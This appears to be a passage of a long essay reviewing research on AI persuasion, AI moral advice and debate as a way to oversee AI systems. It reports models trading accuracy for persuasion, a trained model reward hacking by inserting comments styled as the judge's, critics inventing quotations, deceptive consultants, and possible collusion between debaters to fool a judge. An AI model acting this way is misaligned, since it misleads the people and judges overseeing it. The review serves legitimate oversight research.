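The most effective post-training method used a second model, trained on more than 56,000 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the first model drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's mind most. On average, this added 2.3 points to the 7.3 that openly available models achieved without it. It raised one small model with eight billion parameters from about 6 points to 9. Hackenburg and colleagues found that this made the model at least as persuasive as a much larger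 version of GPT-4o, so a developer doesn't need a leading model to build a strong persuader.

The researchers also gave the models one of eight instructions, chosen at random for each conversation. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved people 8.3 points. Those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them 10.6 points, which is the 27% gain. Moral reframing, which means arguing for a policy by appealing to moral values the listener already holds, did significantly worse than the plain instruction. So did deep canvassing, a door-to-door campaigning technique that relies on listening and sharing personal experience.

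On these issues, these models persuaded fewer people when they followed that instruction, perhaps because appeals to values left less room for facts. This doesn't show that moral arguments are weak, but an advocate for fish might still do better by describing the morphine experiments than by telling pet owners that they already care about animals.

Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than ten under the other instructions. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the study's conditions.

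This link is a correlation between conditions, because the researchers randomly assigned the instructions but not the number of claims. A model told to use facts may also choose more relevant points or sound more confident. Nobody randomly deleted claims from a fixed set, which is the method suggested in the table above, so the 0.3-point figure may include the effects of other changes.

Fact-checking rated 81% of the claims as more true than false, but changes that made models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The table shows four other changes.

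| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the reply with the highest predicted persuasion (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Newer post-training by the developer (GPT-4o) | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Training on successful earlier conversations (open models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
| Telling a model to invent information | −0.7, not significant | −2.5 |

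The last row suggests that being false doesn't make a claim more persuasive. A model that made up more of its information was no more persuasive, and once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, they found no evidence that inaccurate ones had an additional effect. The false claims probably appear because a model producing a great many claims runs short of accurate ones.

The researchers also estimated the effect of combining all the most persuasive settings. Agreement would rise by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who were initially opposed. The model would make 22.5 claims per conversation, about seven of them inaccurate (30%), compared with a study average of 5.6 claims, about one of them inaccurate (16%).

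A person who hears ten true and relevant facts in favor of a proposal should usually become more favorable to it. But a capable model can produce twenty claims for almost any position, so the number it gives reflects its instructions more than the merits of the case. Hearing many facts for one side could therefore be almost no evidence that the side is right, even if most of the facts are true. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test this directly, because they had no way to determine which side of a political issue was right.

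### Good reasons, absurd reasons and no reasons

Landes and colleagues studied moral advice by varying its source, the source's past record and the reasons given, one at a time. In one of their everyday dilemmas, a person has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds that it would sell for $300 online. GPT-4o wrote four sentences in favor of each choice. The selfish advice was that the higher price was a fair market opportunity and that the uncle would understand. The altruistic advice was about trust and keeping one's word. UK participants marked what the person should do on a scale from −50 (selfish) to 50 (altruistic).

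The first study, with 189 people, tested whether it matters who the advice is said to come from. GPT-4o wrote all the advice. Half the participants read that it came from ChatGPT, and the other half that it came from Frederick Shields, who had a PhD in philosophy. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read altruistic advice. The named source made no significant difference, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT (58 against 51 out of 100).

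The published figures are too imprecise to show that the two sources were equally persuasive. They imply a margin of error of about 11 points on the difference between the sources, nearly as large as the whole effect of the advice.

The second study, with 490 people, tested the effect of the system's past record, and its results are clearer. Participants first asked a chatbot called AdviceAI for help with problems of their own choosing. It gave half of them useful advice and the rest almost useless advice, such as telling someone whose teammates were not doing their share to try daily interpretive dance and buy three kinds of potted plant. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the useful version at 38 and the useless one at −33. Everyone then saw one of the prepared passages about the laptop, or about a used car, presented as if AdviceAI had just written it.

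People followed AdviceAI's advice even after seeing its bad record. According to the study's estimates, the version with a good record moved people 18 points toward the selfish choice when it recommended that, and 6 points toward the altruistic choice when it recommended that. The version with a bad record moved them 18 and 11 points. The difference between the two versions was not statistically significant, and the margin of error makes it unlikely that the bad record reduced AdviceAI's influence by more than about a fifth. Goldman thought that an expert's past record might be the novice's best evidence, but seeing a terrible record made no detectable difference to how far these people followed the next piece of advice.

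Participants seem to have judged each answer separately. Their ratings of the useless version rose from −33 to about 1 after the sensible passage about the laptop or car. A panel might likewise judge an advocate's clear page about fish separately from the bad advice it gave about hospital beds the week before.

The third study, with 663 people, tested the reasons themselves. AdviceAI first gave everyone useful answers, then always recommended the selfish choice, but with one of three kinds of support. The table's figure for the shift with good reasons is a rough calculation from the published averages.

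| Support for the recommendation | Example | Average shift toward the selfish choice |
|---|---|---|
| Good reasons | The sale is a fair market opportunity, and the uncle will understand | About 10 points |
| No reasons | A recommendation, then a neutral summary of the dilemma | 7 points |
| Absurd reasons | Laptops may become sentient and feel unappreciated at $200 | −7 points |

The difference between good reasons and none was not statistically significant. Absurd reasons backfired, making people more altruistic. Landes and colleagues had not predicted this before collecting the data and advise caution about it. They also report that Krügel and colleagues independently obtained a similar result in 2026. In a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save others, adding a short justification to ChatGPT's recommendation did not make it more persuasive.

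### A minimum standard for arguments

Landes and colleagues conclude that people follow an AI system's moral advice if it "seems good enough". On this account, a reader checks the advice for obvious faults and, finding none, moves toward the recommendation because the system made it. Many philosophers object to this kind of deference in moral matters. If the account is right, better reasons would not persuade the reader further, because the argument has already passed the check.

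When asked, people rated good reasons as better than no reasons and said the good reasons had made them rethink more, but their answers to the dilemmas hardly reflected this. A citizen who gives the advocate's case nine out of ten for reasoning may therefore have changed their mind no more than one who gives a worse case six.

If this is how the twelve citizens judge arguments, their approval is weak evidence. Suppose that 98% of a capable system's arguments pass the check when they are for the right side, and 90% pass when they are for the wrong side. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09, which would raise an undecided citizen's confidence that the argument is for the right side from 50% to 52%. A failure has a ratio of 0.02/0.10, or 0.2, which would lower it from 50% to 17%. The check catches nonsense, but a capable system seldom produces any, and an operator could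 have another model remove it before anyone read it.

However, the evidence for a minimum standard is weaker than it first appears. The published figures suggest that good reasons moved people about 3 points further than no reasons did, with a margin of error of about 4, so good reasons could have added nothing to the shift or doubled it. The study also had no group that answered the question twice without getting a recommendation. People began well on the altruistic side, so some of the 7-point shift after a recommendation without reasons may have been drift toward the middle.

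Another possibility is that the experiment shows only that spelling out a familiar and rather weak reason adds little. Even the version without reasons recommended selling the laptop "for more money" and mentioned the $300 offer, which is the main reason for the selfish choice and obvious to any adult. The good reasons were not especially strong either. In the first study, people rated the quality of the selfish advice at 39 out of 100, compared with 79 for the altruistic advice.

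This would also explain why Landes and colleagues seem to disagree with Hackenburg and colleagues. If people only applied a minimum standard, twenty relevant claims should persuade them no more than five, but conversations with more claims tended to be more persuasive. Many listeners probably didn't know the political facts, whereas everyone already knows that $300 is more than $200. The argument about fish includes both new and familiar material. Most citizens have never heard that lidocaine calms an injured trout, so hearing more evidence of that kind could persuade them further. They already have views about whether suffering matters, and may accept the moral principle as long as nothing about it looks wrong.

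The city could test this by preparing four versions of the case for fish, all the same length. The first would only recommend the change, the second would add a single relevant experiment, the third would give the full evidence, and the fourth would also answer the main objections. If people apply a minimum standard, the first acceptable version should persuade them about as well as the last. If they weigh reasons, each version should persuade them more than the one before. The city should run a separate test for the moral principle, with better and worse reasons for it, because people could treat moral and factual premises differently.

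### Ratings of moral reasoning

Other researchers have asked people to rate an AI system's moral reasoning rather than measuring whether it changed their minds. In an early example, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 286 American adults read ten pairs of short passages. Each passage explained why an act, such as robbing someone at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, was or wasn't wrong. GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair, and the other was the best answer the researchers found among those of 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course.

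Participants weren't told at first that a computer had written any of the passages, and only seven guessed. They judged GPT-4's passages to come from a more intelligent, fair, trustworthy and virtuous author, and agreed with those passages more often. The two authors did not differ significantly in how compassionate they seemed. The preference for GPT-4 was consistent but modest. On a scale from −10 to 10, where either extreme would mean preferring the same author on all ten pairs, the median for overall quality was 1.4 in GPT-4's favor.

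When the researchers revealed that GPT-4 had written half the passages, 80% of participants could pick out its work more than half the time. Participants most often mentioned differences in word choice and length. GPT-4's passages were about 25% longer on average, even after the researchers had limited their length.

In 2025, *Scientific Reports*, which had published the study, published a reply titled *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*. The study's design can't rule out this explanation. Aharoni and colleagues acknowledge that style and content are hard to separate, because people use a passage's wording to judge its meaning and quality. In the example they print, a student and GPT-4 both condemn a robbery. The student writes that the robber "hurt an innocent man", while GPT-4 writes of a violation of "safety and personal autonomy". A reader who prefers GPT-4's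 passage may have found a better reason in it, or may just like its more formal vocabulary.

A stronger test would compare the AI system with an expert and keep the style similar. Danica Dillion and colleagues met the first condition in 2025 by comparing GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes The Ethicist, an advice column in the *New York Times*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and thought GPT-4o's was more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate, with no significant difference in nuance. The early version of the paper, quoted in Scientific American, concluded that language models had "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning".

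That conclusion assumes that laypeople can recognize moral expertise, which the moral credentials problem puts in doubt. The ratings show only how good the advice seemed. The published version has a more careful title, which refers to "perceived moral expertise".

In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) also used Appiah's column, but they gave GPT-4 one of his replies as an example so that its style would be similar to his. In a pilot study where readers did not know who wrote the advice, members of the public found GPT-4's more useful in 60% of comparisons. Business students were almost evenly split, at 51%. A small group of ethicists and clergy chose GPT-4's advice in 56% of comparisons, which was not significantly different from an even split.

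GPT-4 did about as well as a professional ethicist even after the researchers had removed some of the difference in style. One sample reply cannot remove all of that difference, though, and Meincke and colleagues say that future work still needs to separate the substance of the advice from its smooth delivery. A useful next step would be to have one editor rewrite both sets of advice, then check that the rewriting left out none of the reasons.

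Their main experiment isolated the effect of knowing the source. Two groups, of 211 and 212 people, compared the same pairs of replies, but only the first group knew which reply came from the AI system. That group chose the AI's advice 46.8% of the time, and the other group chose it 53.7% of the time. Since both groups read the same words, the difference of about 7 percentage points comes from the label. A third group had to choose an adviser before seeing any advice, and picked the AI system only 27.4% of the time. Their question was worded differently, so this figure is harder to compare with the others.

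In all three of these projects, readers compared two texts on the same question. This resembles the contest that Goldman had in mind, except that neither author could answer the other. Appiah never pointed out a consideration that GPT-4 had missed, for example, and GPT-4 never had to respond to him. The ratings therefore measured apparent quality rather than dialectical superiority.

### Distrusting the adviser and following the advice

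People often say they distrust moral advice from machines. According to Landes and colleagues, Myers and Everett found in 2025 that people trust a human moral adviser more than an AI one even when both give identical advice. The title of Myers and Everett's paper adds that people expect artificial advisers to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian advisers. Some of the twelve citizens may therefore be wary of the fish advocate as soon as it starts comparing amounts of suffering, whether or not its argument is sound.

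This wariness may not affect their votes. In the first two studies by Landes and colleagues, people rated ChatGPT lower than the philosopher and the useless chatbot lower than the useful one, but followed the lower-rated adviser's advice no less. A city that asked citizens only how much they trusted the system would therefore learn little about how much it changed their minds.

A lot of earlier research on advice points the other way. Scientific American's *Please Don’t Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* cites a 2023 review of many studies, which found that people were more likely to take advice from someone they saw as an expert. *A moral Turing test* found that people agreed more with moral justifications they believed a human had written, regardless of who wrote them. But people judged for themselves who had written each justification, and they may have assumed that the ones they liked were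 human. To show that the belief came first, researchers have to label the justifications at random, as Meincke and colleagues did with their labels.

The effect of trust was also hard to detect when an AI system directly contradicted people. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026), 56 people aged 19 to 28 and 74 people aged 65 to 83 considered two well-known dilemmas. In one, pulling a switch would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five. In the other, the only way to save the five was to push a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. After deciding, each participant watched a video of ChatGPT producing an argument for the opposite view, read the argument aloud, and decided again.

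About a third of participants reversed their judgment, 32% on the switch dilemma and 37% on the footbridge dilemma. The table compares the two age groups.

| Dilemma | Younger adults who reversed | Older adults who reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 23% | 39% |
| Footbridge | 32% | 41% |

The overall difference between the age groups was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.08), although older adults changed their ratings significantly more on the switch dilemma. Age may not be the cause, since 84% of the younger adults had used a language model before, compared with 12% of the older ones. Older adults who reversed their judgment about the footbridge scored lower on most tests of memory, reasoning and verbal ability than those who did not, but there was no such pattern for the switch.

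Neither general trust in AI nor experience with language models predicted who would change their mind. People who had found a decision difficult were more likely to reverse it, and on the switch dilemma, people who had felt less confident were too. This is partly reassuring, since people who are unsure have more reason to listen, but it also means that an AI system has the most influence over the people who are least able to tell whether it is right.

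The reversal rates do not show how persuasive ChatGPT's arguments were compared with anyone else's. Tamura and colleagues had no group that read arguments by people, and none that decided twice without an argument in between. A move from "somewhat inappropriate" to "somewhat appropriate" also counted as a reversal, though only one step on a six-point scale. Because an experimenter reminded participants of their first answer just before the video, some may have felt they were supposed to reconsider.

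Nobody defended the participant's original judgment. Participants in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues and by Landes and colleagues also heard from one AI system with no rival, so these studies tested apparent quality rather than dialectical superiority. The difference matters most if people do apply a minimum standard. Without a rival to point out the fault that would make an argument fail, readers have to spot it themselves. But if both sides' arguments still seemed good enough after each side had attacked the other's, the citizens would need some other way to choose.

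## Giving the argument an opponent

One way to choose between two arguments that both seem good is to keep the speakers arguing until they disagree about something small enough to check. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train and supervise AI systems that know more than the people supervising them. In the simplest version, two systems receive a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge then decides which system gave the most true, useful information. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

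The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues tested this informally with photographs of cats and dogs that the debaters could see and the judge could not. Suppose an honest debater says that a small rectangle marks the cat's green eye. The liar, who claims that the animal is a dog, has to explain the green and says it is a blade of grass. The honest debater can answer that grass would also show green at the rectangle's top or bottom edge, but there is no green there. To refute a lie, the honest debater needs to find only one place where it doesn't fit the picture. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, but they say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds in other settings.

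The debaters need to be about equally capable, because a much stronger one could tell lies that its opponent cannot expose. The easiest way to match them is to use two copies of one model. Using copies was a problem for Goldman's cue, because a win could not show superior expertise, but debate doesn't depend on that inference. If the debaters are equally able, the winner's advantage should come from having the better case.

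Goldman's cue depends on the whole exchange, but a debater can win the debate game by showing that one of its rival's claims is false, even if it leaves the others unanswered. A panel that counted rebuttals would therefore not be following the game's scoring rule.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Irving and colleagues illustrate the narrowing with prime numbers. Suppose a dishonest debater says there are 170 primes below 1,000, when there are 168, and the judge has no time to count. The opponent asks how many lie below 500 and how many above. The liar must give two numbers that add up to 170, so at least one of them is wrong, and the opponent says which. The liar has to split that half in the same way. After about ten rounds, the dispute has shrunk to a single number. The liar may have to claim that 507 is prime, for example, which the judge can disprove by dividing it by 3.

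The judge never learns how many primes there are and sees only one path through a very large calculation. That path is still good evidence about the rest, because the opponent could have chosen whichever path made a lie easiest to expose. Twenty rounds would be enough to search a million numbers. Irving and colleagues prove that with ideal debaters, a judge who can check only short calculations could decide any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving them would take impossibly long.

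### The fish argument as a debate

Suppose the city sets up such a debate between two copies of its system. The advocate says that the city's advice should give the suffering of farmed fish the same weight as that of mammals, and the opponent may attack any step in the argument.

The opponent could begin with the biology and say that an injured trout reacts only by reflex. The advocate answers that lidocaine reduces the reaction and cites an experiment. The opponent denies that the experiment found this. A clerk then opens the paper and reads out the sentence that reports the result. This check plays the same role as dividing 507 by 3, because it shows all twelve citizens which debater said something false.

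But the sentence settles only what one experiment found, and whether fish consciously suffer depends on many experiments together. Irving and colleagues recognize this difficulty and suggest that a debater could summarize all the evidence and say how confident it is in each part, so that the opponent can attack any overstated part. They are not sure that this would work in general.

The opponent might instead accept the biology and attack the principle that equally intense suffering matters equally in any animal. The opponent says that if your dog and a stranger's pig are in equal pain, you should help the dog first. The advocate replies that this is about who owes help, not whose pain matters more. The opponent says that a pig's pain still matters more than a trout's, because a pig has a richer life. The advocate replies that a richer life may make death a greater loss but doesn't make a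 minute of equal pain any worse, and the opponent disagrees.

The debate has now narrowed to one sentence, as it did with the primes. Does a minute of equally intense pain matter less in an animal with a simpler life? Every citizen can understand the question, and they have no facts left to look up. The debate ends with seven of them answering no and five answering yes.

Anyone who can divide will agree about 507, but careful people could go on disagreeing about the minute of pain. Irving and colleagues would end a debate when one side no longer believes that another statement could change the judge's mind. The judge's mind is made up about the primes because the judge has checked the answer, whereas a settled vote on the principle shows only that the citizens have stopped changing their minds. (A constructivist might give the vote more weight, if moral truth depends on what people would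 accept after hearing the best objections.) Irving and colleagues acknowledge that it is easy to believe in debate about cats and dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions. In particular, they wonder whether a debate could talk people out of mistaken moral views they already held.

An argument that mixes facts with values also makes a dishonest debater harder to detect. A debater trying to win will contest the step where the judge is easiest to persuade, which may not be the weakest step in the rival's argument. If the opponent never challenges the fish biology, the biology may be sound, or the opponent may expect to do better with an appeal about dogs.

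### What the first experiments found

In the first test, Irving and colleagues gave two programs an image of a handwritten digit and had them argue about which digit it was by revealing one pixel at a time instead of using words. The judge, another program, saw only the revealed pixels. It identified 59.4% of digits from six pixels chosen at random. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4% of the time if it didn't.

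The first experiments with people were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 14 professional writers read science fiction stories and wrote short arguments, with supporting quotations, for a right or a wrong answer to questions about them. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds to look at a story and choose between two answers. The quotations made the workers more accurate, but adding the arguments did not clearly improve their accuracy further.

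The workers had seen two independent arguments and no replies, so the next experiment added replies. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), judges who had done well in a trial round could spend up to five minutes on each judgment. They chose the right answer 74.8% of the time with the story and quotations alone, and 72.2% of the time with arguments and replies as well, a difference that was not statistically significant.

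Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, changed the design so that judges could not read the story at all but could question the debaters and ask for more rounds. Many of the debaters belonged to New York University's debate team. They could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. The researchers also introduced consultancy as a comparison, in which a single expert argued for an assigned answer that was right half the time.

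In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used similar stories but had AI systems argue. For each turn, a model wrote 16 drafts, and another model picked the one most likely to persuade the judge. The table shows how often judges in the two experiments chose the right answer. The ratios use the same rough conversion from accuracy as before.

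| Experiment | Who argued | Who judged | Consultancy | Debate | Implied ratio, consultancy | Implied ratio, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 74% | 84% | 2.8 | 5.3 |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 80% | 78% | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Khan and colleagues | AI systems | People | 78% | 88% | 3.5 | 7.3 |
| Khan and colleagues | AI systems | AI systems | 54% | 76% | 1.2 | 3.2 |

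Without any help, the people in the study by Khan and colleagues were right 60% of the time and the AI judges 48%. So winning a debate could be fairly strong evidence that an answer is right, at least when the question is about a story.

In Michael and colleagues' experiments, debate had no advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 did the arguing. As a debater, GPT-4 offered less useful evidence than people did and responded less well to its opponent. It was also bad at deception, which partly explains why judges did well in consultancy. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Human consultants were much better at deception and fooled the judge 40% of the time when they defended the wrong answer. In about half of all mistakes in human consultancy, the judge had failed to get a dishonest consultant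 to reveal key evidence that an opponent could have quoted in a debate.

Most encouragingly, Khan and colleagues found that AI judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. Like Khan and colleagues, Hackenburg and colleagues chose the most persuasive of many drafts, which made their lone persuader more effective but somewhat less accurate. When both debaters had this help, the one defending the truth gained more from it.

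Later in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate on mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate's gains over consultancy were smaller in this study, and that debate had little or no effect when a weak judge could see the same material as the debaters.

### The hidden story and the genuine quotation

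In the experiments where debate helped most, the specific thing the judges lacked was the story, and each quotation gave them a piece of it. Irving and colleagues had foreseen that debaters must be able to reveal something that cannot be a lie, since nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if the coin stays hidden. The software met this need by marking quotations that really came from the story. Very little text was enough, with human debaters revealing about 3.5% of a story on average.

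Judges' access to the text may also explain why debate failed in some experiments. In both experiments by Parrish and colleagues, judges could look at the story and already had the best quotations, and the arguments didn't help them. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage in other experiments shrank when judges could see the passage, which suggests that part of the benefit came from finding evidence rather than testing arguments. The experiments also differed in the judges' time, the debaters' skill and the chance to ask questions, so access to the text probably isn't the whole explanation.

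A moral dispute usually has no hidden text and no way to verify what the debaters say. No document states whether equal pain matters equally in a trout and a pig. The advocate may have read everything philosophers have written about it, but quoting a passage would show only that someone held that view. The system's advantage over the citizens is that it can think of more arguments and objections, an ability it can't pass on by quoting a text.

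A debate about the biology of fish would be much closer to these experiments. The citizens haven't read the papers, the debaters have, and a clerk can confirm that a quotation is genuine. A genuine quotation can still mislead without its context, but the opponent has every reason to supply it. The 84% and 88% might therefore be a reasonable guide to a debate about what the lidocaine studies found, but not to one about the moral principle. Michael and colleagues warn that debate may work differently on ethical and political questions. Their judges also began with no strong opinions about the stories, whereas a panel judging a moral argument usually will have some.

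### Flaws that nobody can locate

Narrowing a dispute works only if the honest debater can tell where the lie is. Sometimes the debater is certain there is a lie but can't locate it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains it with an example it credits to Barnes, who described the problem in 2020.

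For example, a dishonest debater might claim that a number hundreds of digits long is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but no published method can find its factors in a practical amount of time. To support the claim, the debater divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and says that each range contains no factor. The debater can do this without knowing which of these statements is false. The opponent knows that at least one is false, but not which one, so it has to pick one to challenge and will almost certainly pick a true one.

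The same thing could happen with a long moral argument. Suppose the advocate presents a 300-step argument that starts from the pain of farmed trout and concludes that the lake in the park should be drained. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance that every step is right is about 5%. The opponent can be nearly sure that the argument contains an error and still be unable to tell a citizen which step is wrong.

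Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different game, prover-estimator debate, in which nobody has to find the flaw to stop a false argument from winning. It works like this:

1. The prover gives an answer and breaks the question into a few smaller claims that support it.
2. The estimator gives a probability that each of these claims is true.
3. The prover picks one claim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
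4. The two repeat the process with that claim, until they reach a claim simple enough for a person to judge.
5. In each round, the prover gains in proportion to the size of the estimator's error if it named the right direction, and loses if it named the wrong one.

The prover also gets a reward at the start if its answer fits the estimator's first estimate. Suppose the prover divides the search for factors into 100 ranges. The estimator can give each range a 99% chance of containing no factor. One of those estimates is badly wrong, but the prover can't tell which. If it picks a range at random, the estimate will nearly always be off by only one percentage point, and the prover will earn almost nothing. The prover therefore has to find the mistake in the estimates, whereas in the older game the opponent had to find the lie.

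Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator in this game can keep a dishonest prover's average reward low without much more computing power than the prover has. They also prove that an honest prover can do well against any estimator, but only if its argument meets some demanding conditions.

One is that the prover must be able to answer every smaller claim correctly. Another is stability, which means that small doubts about the smaller claims must not add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. More exactly, an argument is *ρ*-stable if the conclusion has at most a *ρε* chance of being wrong whenever each smaller claim has at most an *ε* chance of being wrong. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that most of them do. A quarter of the favorable studies would have to be mistaken before the majority disappeared, so *ρ* is 4. A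 chain of 100 steps that all have to be true is far more delicate. A 1% doubt about each step could make the conclusion certain to fail, if exactly one step is always wrong, so *ρ* is 100. (The first version of the proof defined stability differently and contained an error, which three of the paper's authors found and corrected. The corrected version dates from July 2026.)

The proof also limits how many smaller claims the prover can offer at once, because its bound on the estimator's work includes a factor of 2^(3*q*) for *q* claims. That factor is 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten.

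When a prover can't find a stable argument, the game rejects the conclusion, even if it is true. That is sensible for safety, but philosophical arguments are often chains that fail if any step fails. The case for draining the lake is one, and a correct argument could have the same structure. The proof also treats people's answers to the simplest questions as the truth. If the last of these questions is whether a minute of equal pain matters less in a trout, the proof assumes that people already have the answer the city is looking for.

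### Training a system against a critic

The experiments up to 2024 mostly asked whether a debate helps the judge who hears it. Debate could also help earlier, during post-training, by stopping a model from learning to persuade instead of to be right. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on competition mathematics. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the ratings that people supply in RLHF. Reward hacking occurs when the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes.

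The researchers trained a model of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In the ordinary version, the judge saw the model's solution and decided whether the answer was right. In the debate version, a critic first argued that the solution was wrong, and earned whatever reward the solver lost. The same model served as both solver and critic. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

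Without a critic, the judge's ratings kept rising while the model's real accuracy peaked and then fell. The model learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or a critic, which appeared in about 90% of its solutions 30% of the way through training and in nearly all of them by 60%. Adding a critic raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7% and kept accuracy near that peak. A model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The gain is only two percentage points, but Kenton and colleagues think the stability matters more. Someone training a model on questions without known answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall.

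In early trials, the critic won almost every time by writing at great length, which the judge mistook for quality, so the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. The critic still quibbled over the wording of problems, and when the judge was weaker, it invented quotations from the solution. A weaker judge did better if the solver could reply. Rewards affected the models' behavior more than instructions did. A solver told to give wrong answers learned to ignore the instruction and became about as accurate as the others, and a critic told to confirm correct solutions attacked them anyway.

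In a blog post with the same title, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a determined defense attorney, who argues the client's side whatever the facts. They don't mind if it lies, because after training they keep only the solver's first answer. But the twelve citizens would have to listen to the critic, so they might benefit more from a system that had faced a critic in training than from watching the solver and critic argue.

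Giving the argument an opponent may not work for moral advice. A critic of a mathematical solution does best when it finds a real mistake, because the judge can often confirm it. Kenton and colleagues expect that when the judge has no objective answer to rely on, plausible or flattering arguments may be much harder to tell from sound ones. The method also needs both systems to try to win. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that two systems that already shared a hidden aim could cooperate to fool the judge.

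### Critics worth hearing and judges who check

Elasky and colleagues asked when a critic helps a weak judge who can see everything. One model wrote a program or solved a logic puzzle and defended its answer. A second copy of the model, the critic, then agreed or disagreed. Because neither model had to defend an answer it considered wrong, the comparison with consultancy is fairer than in the earlier experiments, where the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

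The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, which averages how well the judge recognized correct answers and how well it recognized incorrect ones. It also shows how often the judge did some checking of its own when its verdict was right.

| Debater | Judge | Task | Gain from the critic (points) | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
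| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped only in the three pairs where it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In those pairs, the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to test, while in the other two it tended to summarize them as if they were testimony. Judges improved mostly by rejecting wrong answers they would otherwise have accepted. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, since further replies made no difference to the verdicts.

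Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe a case of each kind in *When does debate help a weak judge?*. In one, a program had to build a tree, a kind of branching network, whose parts added up to a given total. The judge tested the program on the examples supplied and approved it. The critic then pointed out that the smallest possible total was larger than the program assumed, and gave an input on which the program would fail. The judge worked through that input and changed its verdict. In the other case, the critic correctly said that a program failed when the input was zero. The judge drew up a table that appeared to check this but relied on a special rule for zero that the program did not contain. The judge rejected the objection with high confidence.

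Five pairs of models are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, and the three successful pairs were also the most capable. But the distinction between checking and summarizing applies easily to people. A citizen who hears the opponent say that the lidocaine result failed in trout can treat this as testimony and record a point for the opponent, or treat it as a claim and ask the clerk to find the failed experiment. A citizen can check an objection to the moral principle only by consulting their own judgment, and nobody can say in advance whether the critic's judgment is better.

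### A simpler method that did almost as well

A more recent version of the image game raises doubts about why debate sometimes works. The judge was again a small program, which saw 4 of the 36 squares in a picture and had to name what the picture showed. The researchers used six sets of pictures to compare debate with consultancy, in which one agent chose all four squares. They also varied how skillfully the agents chose.

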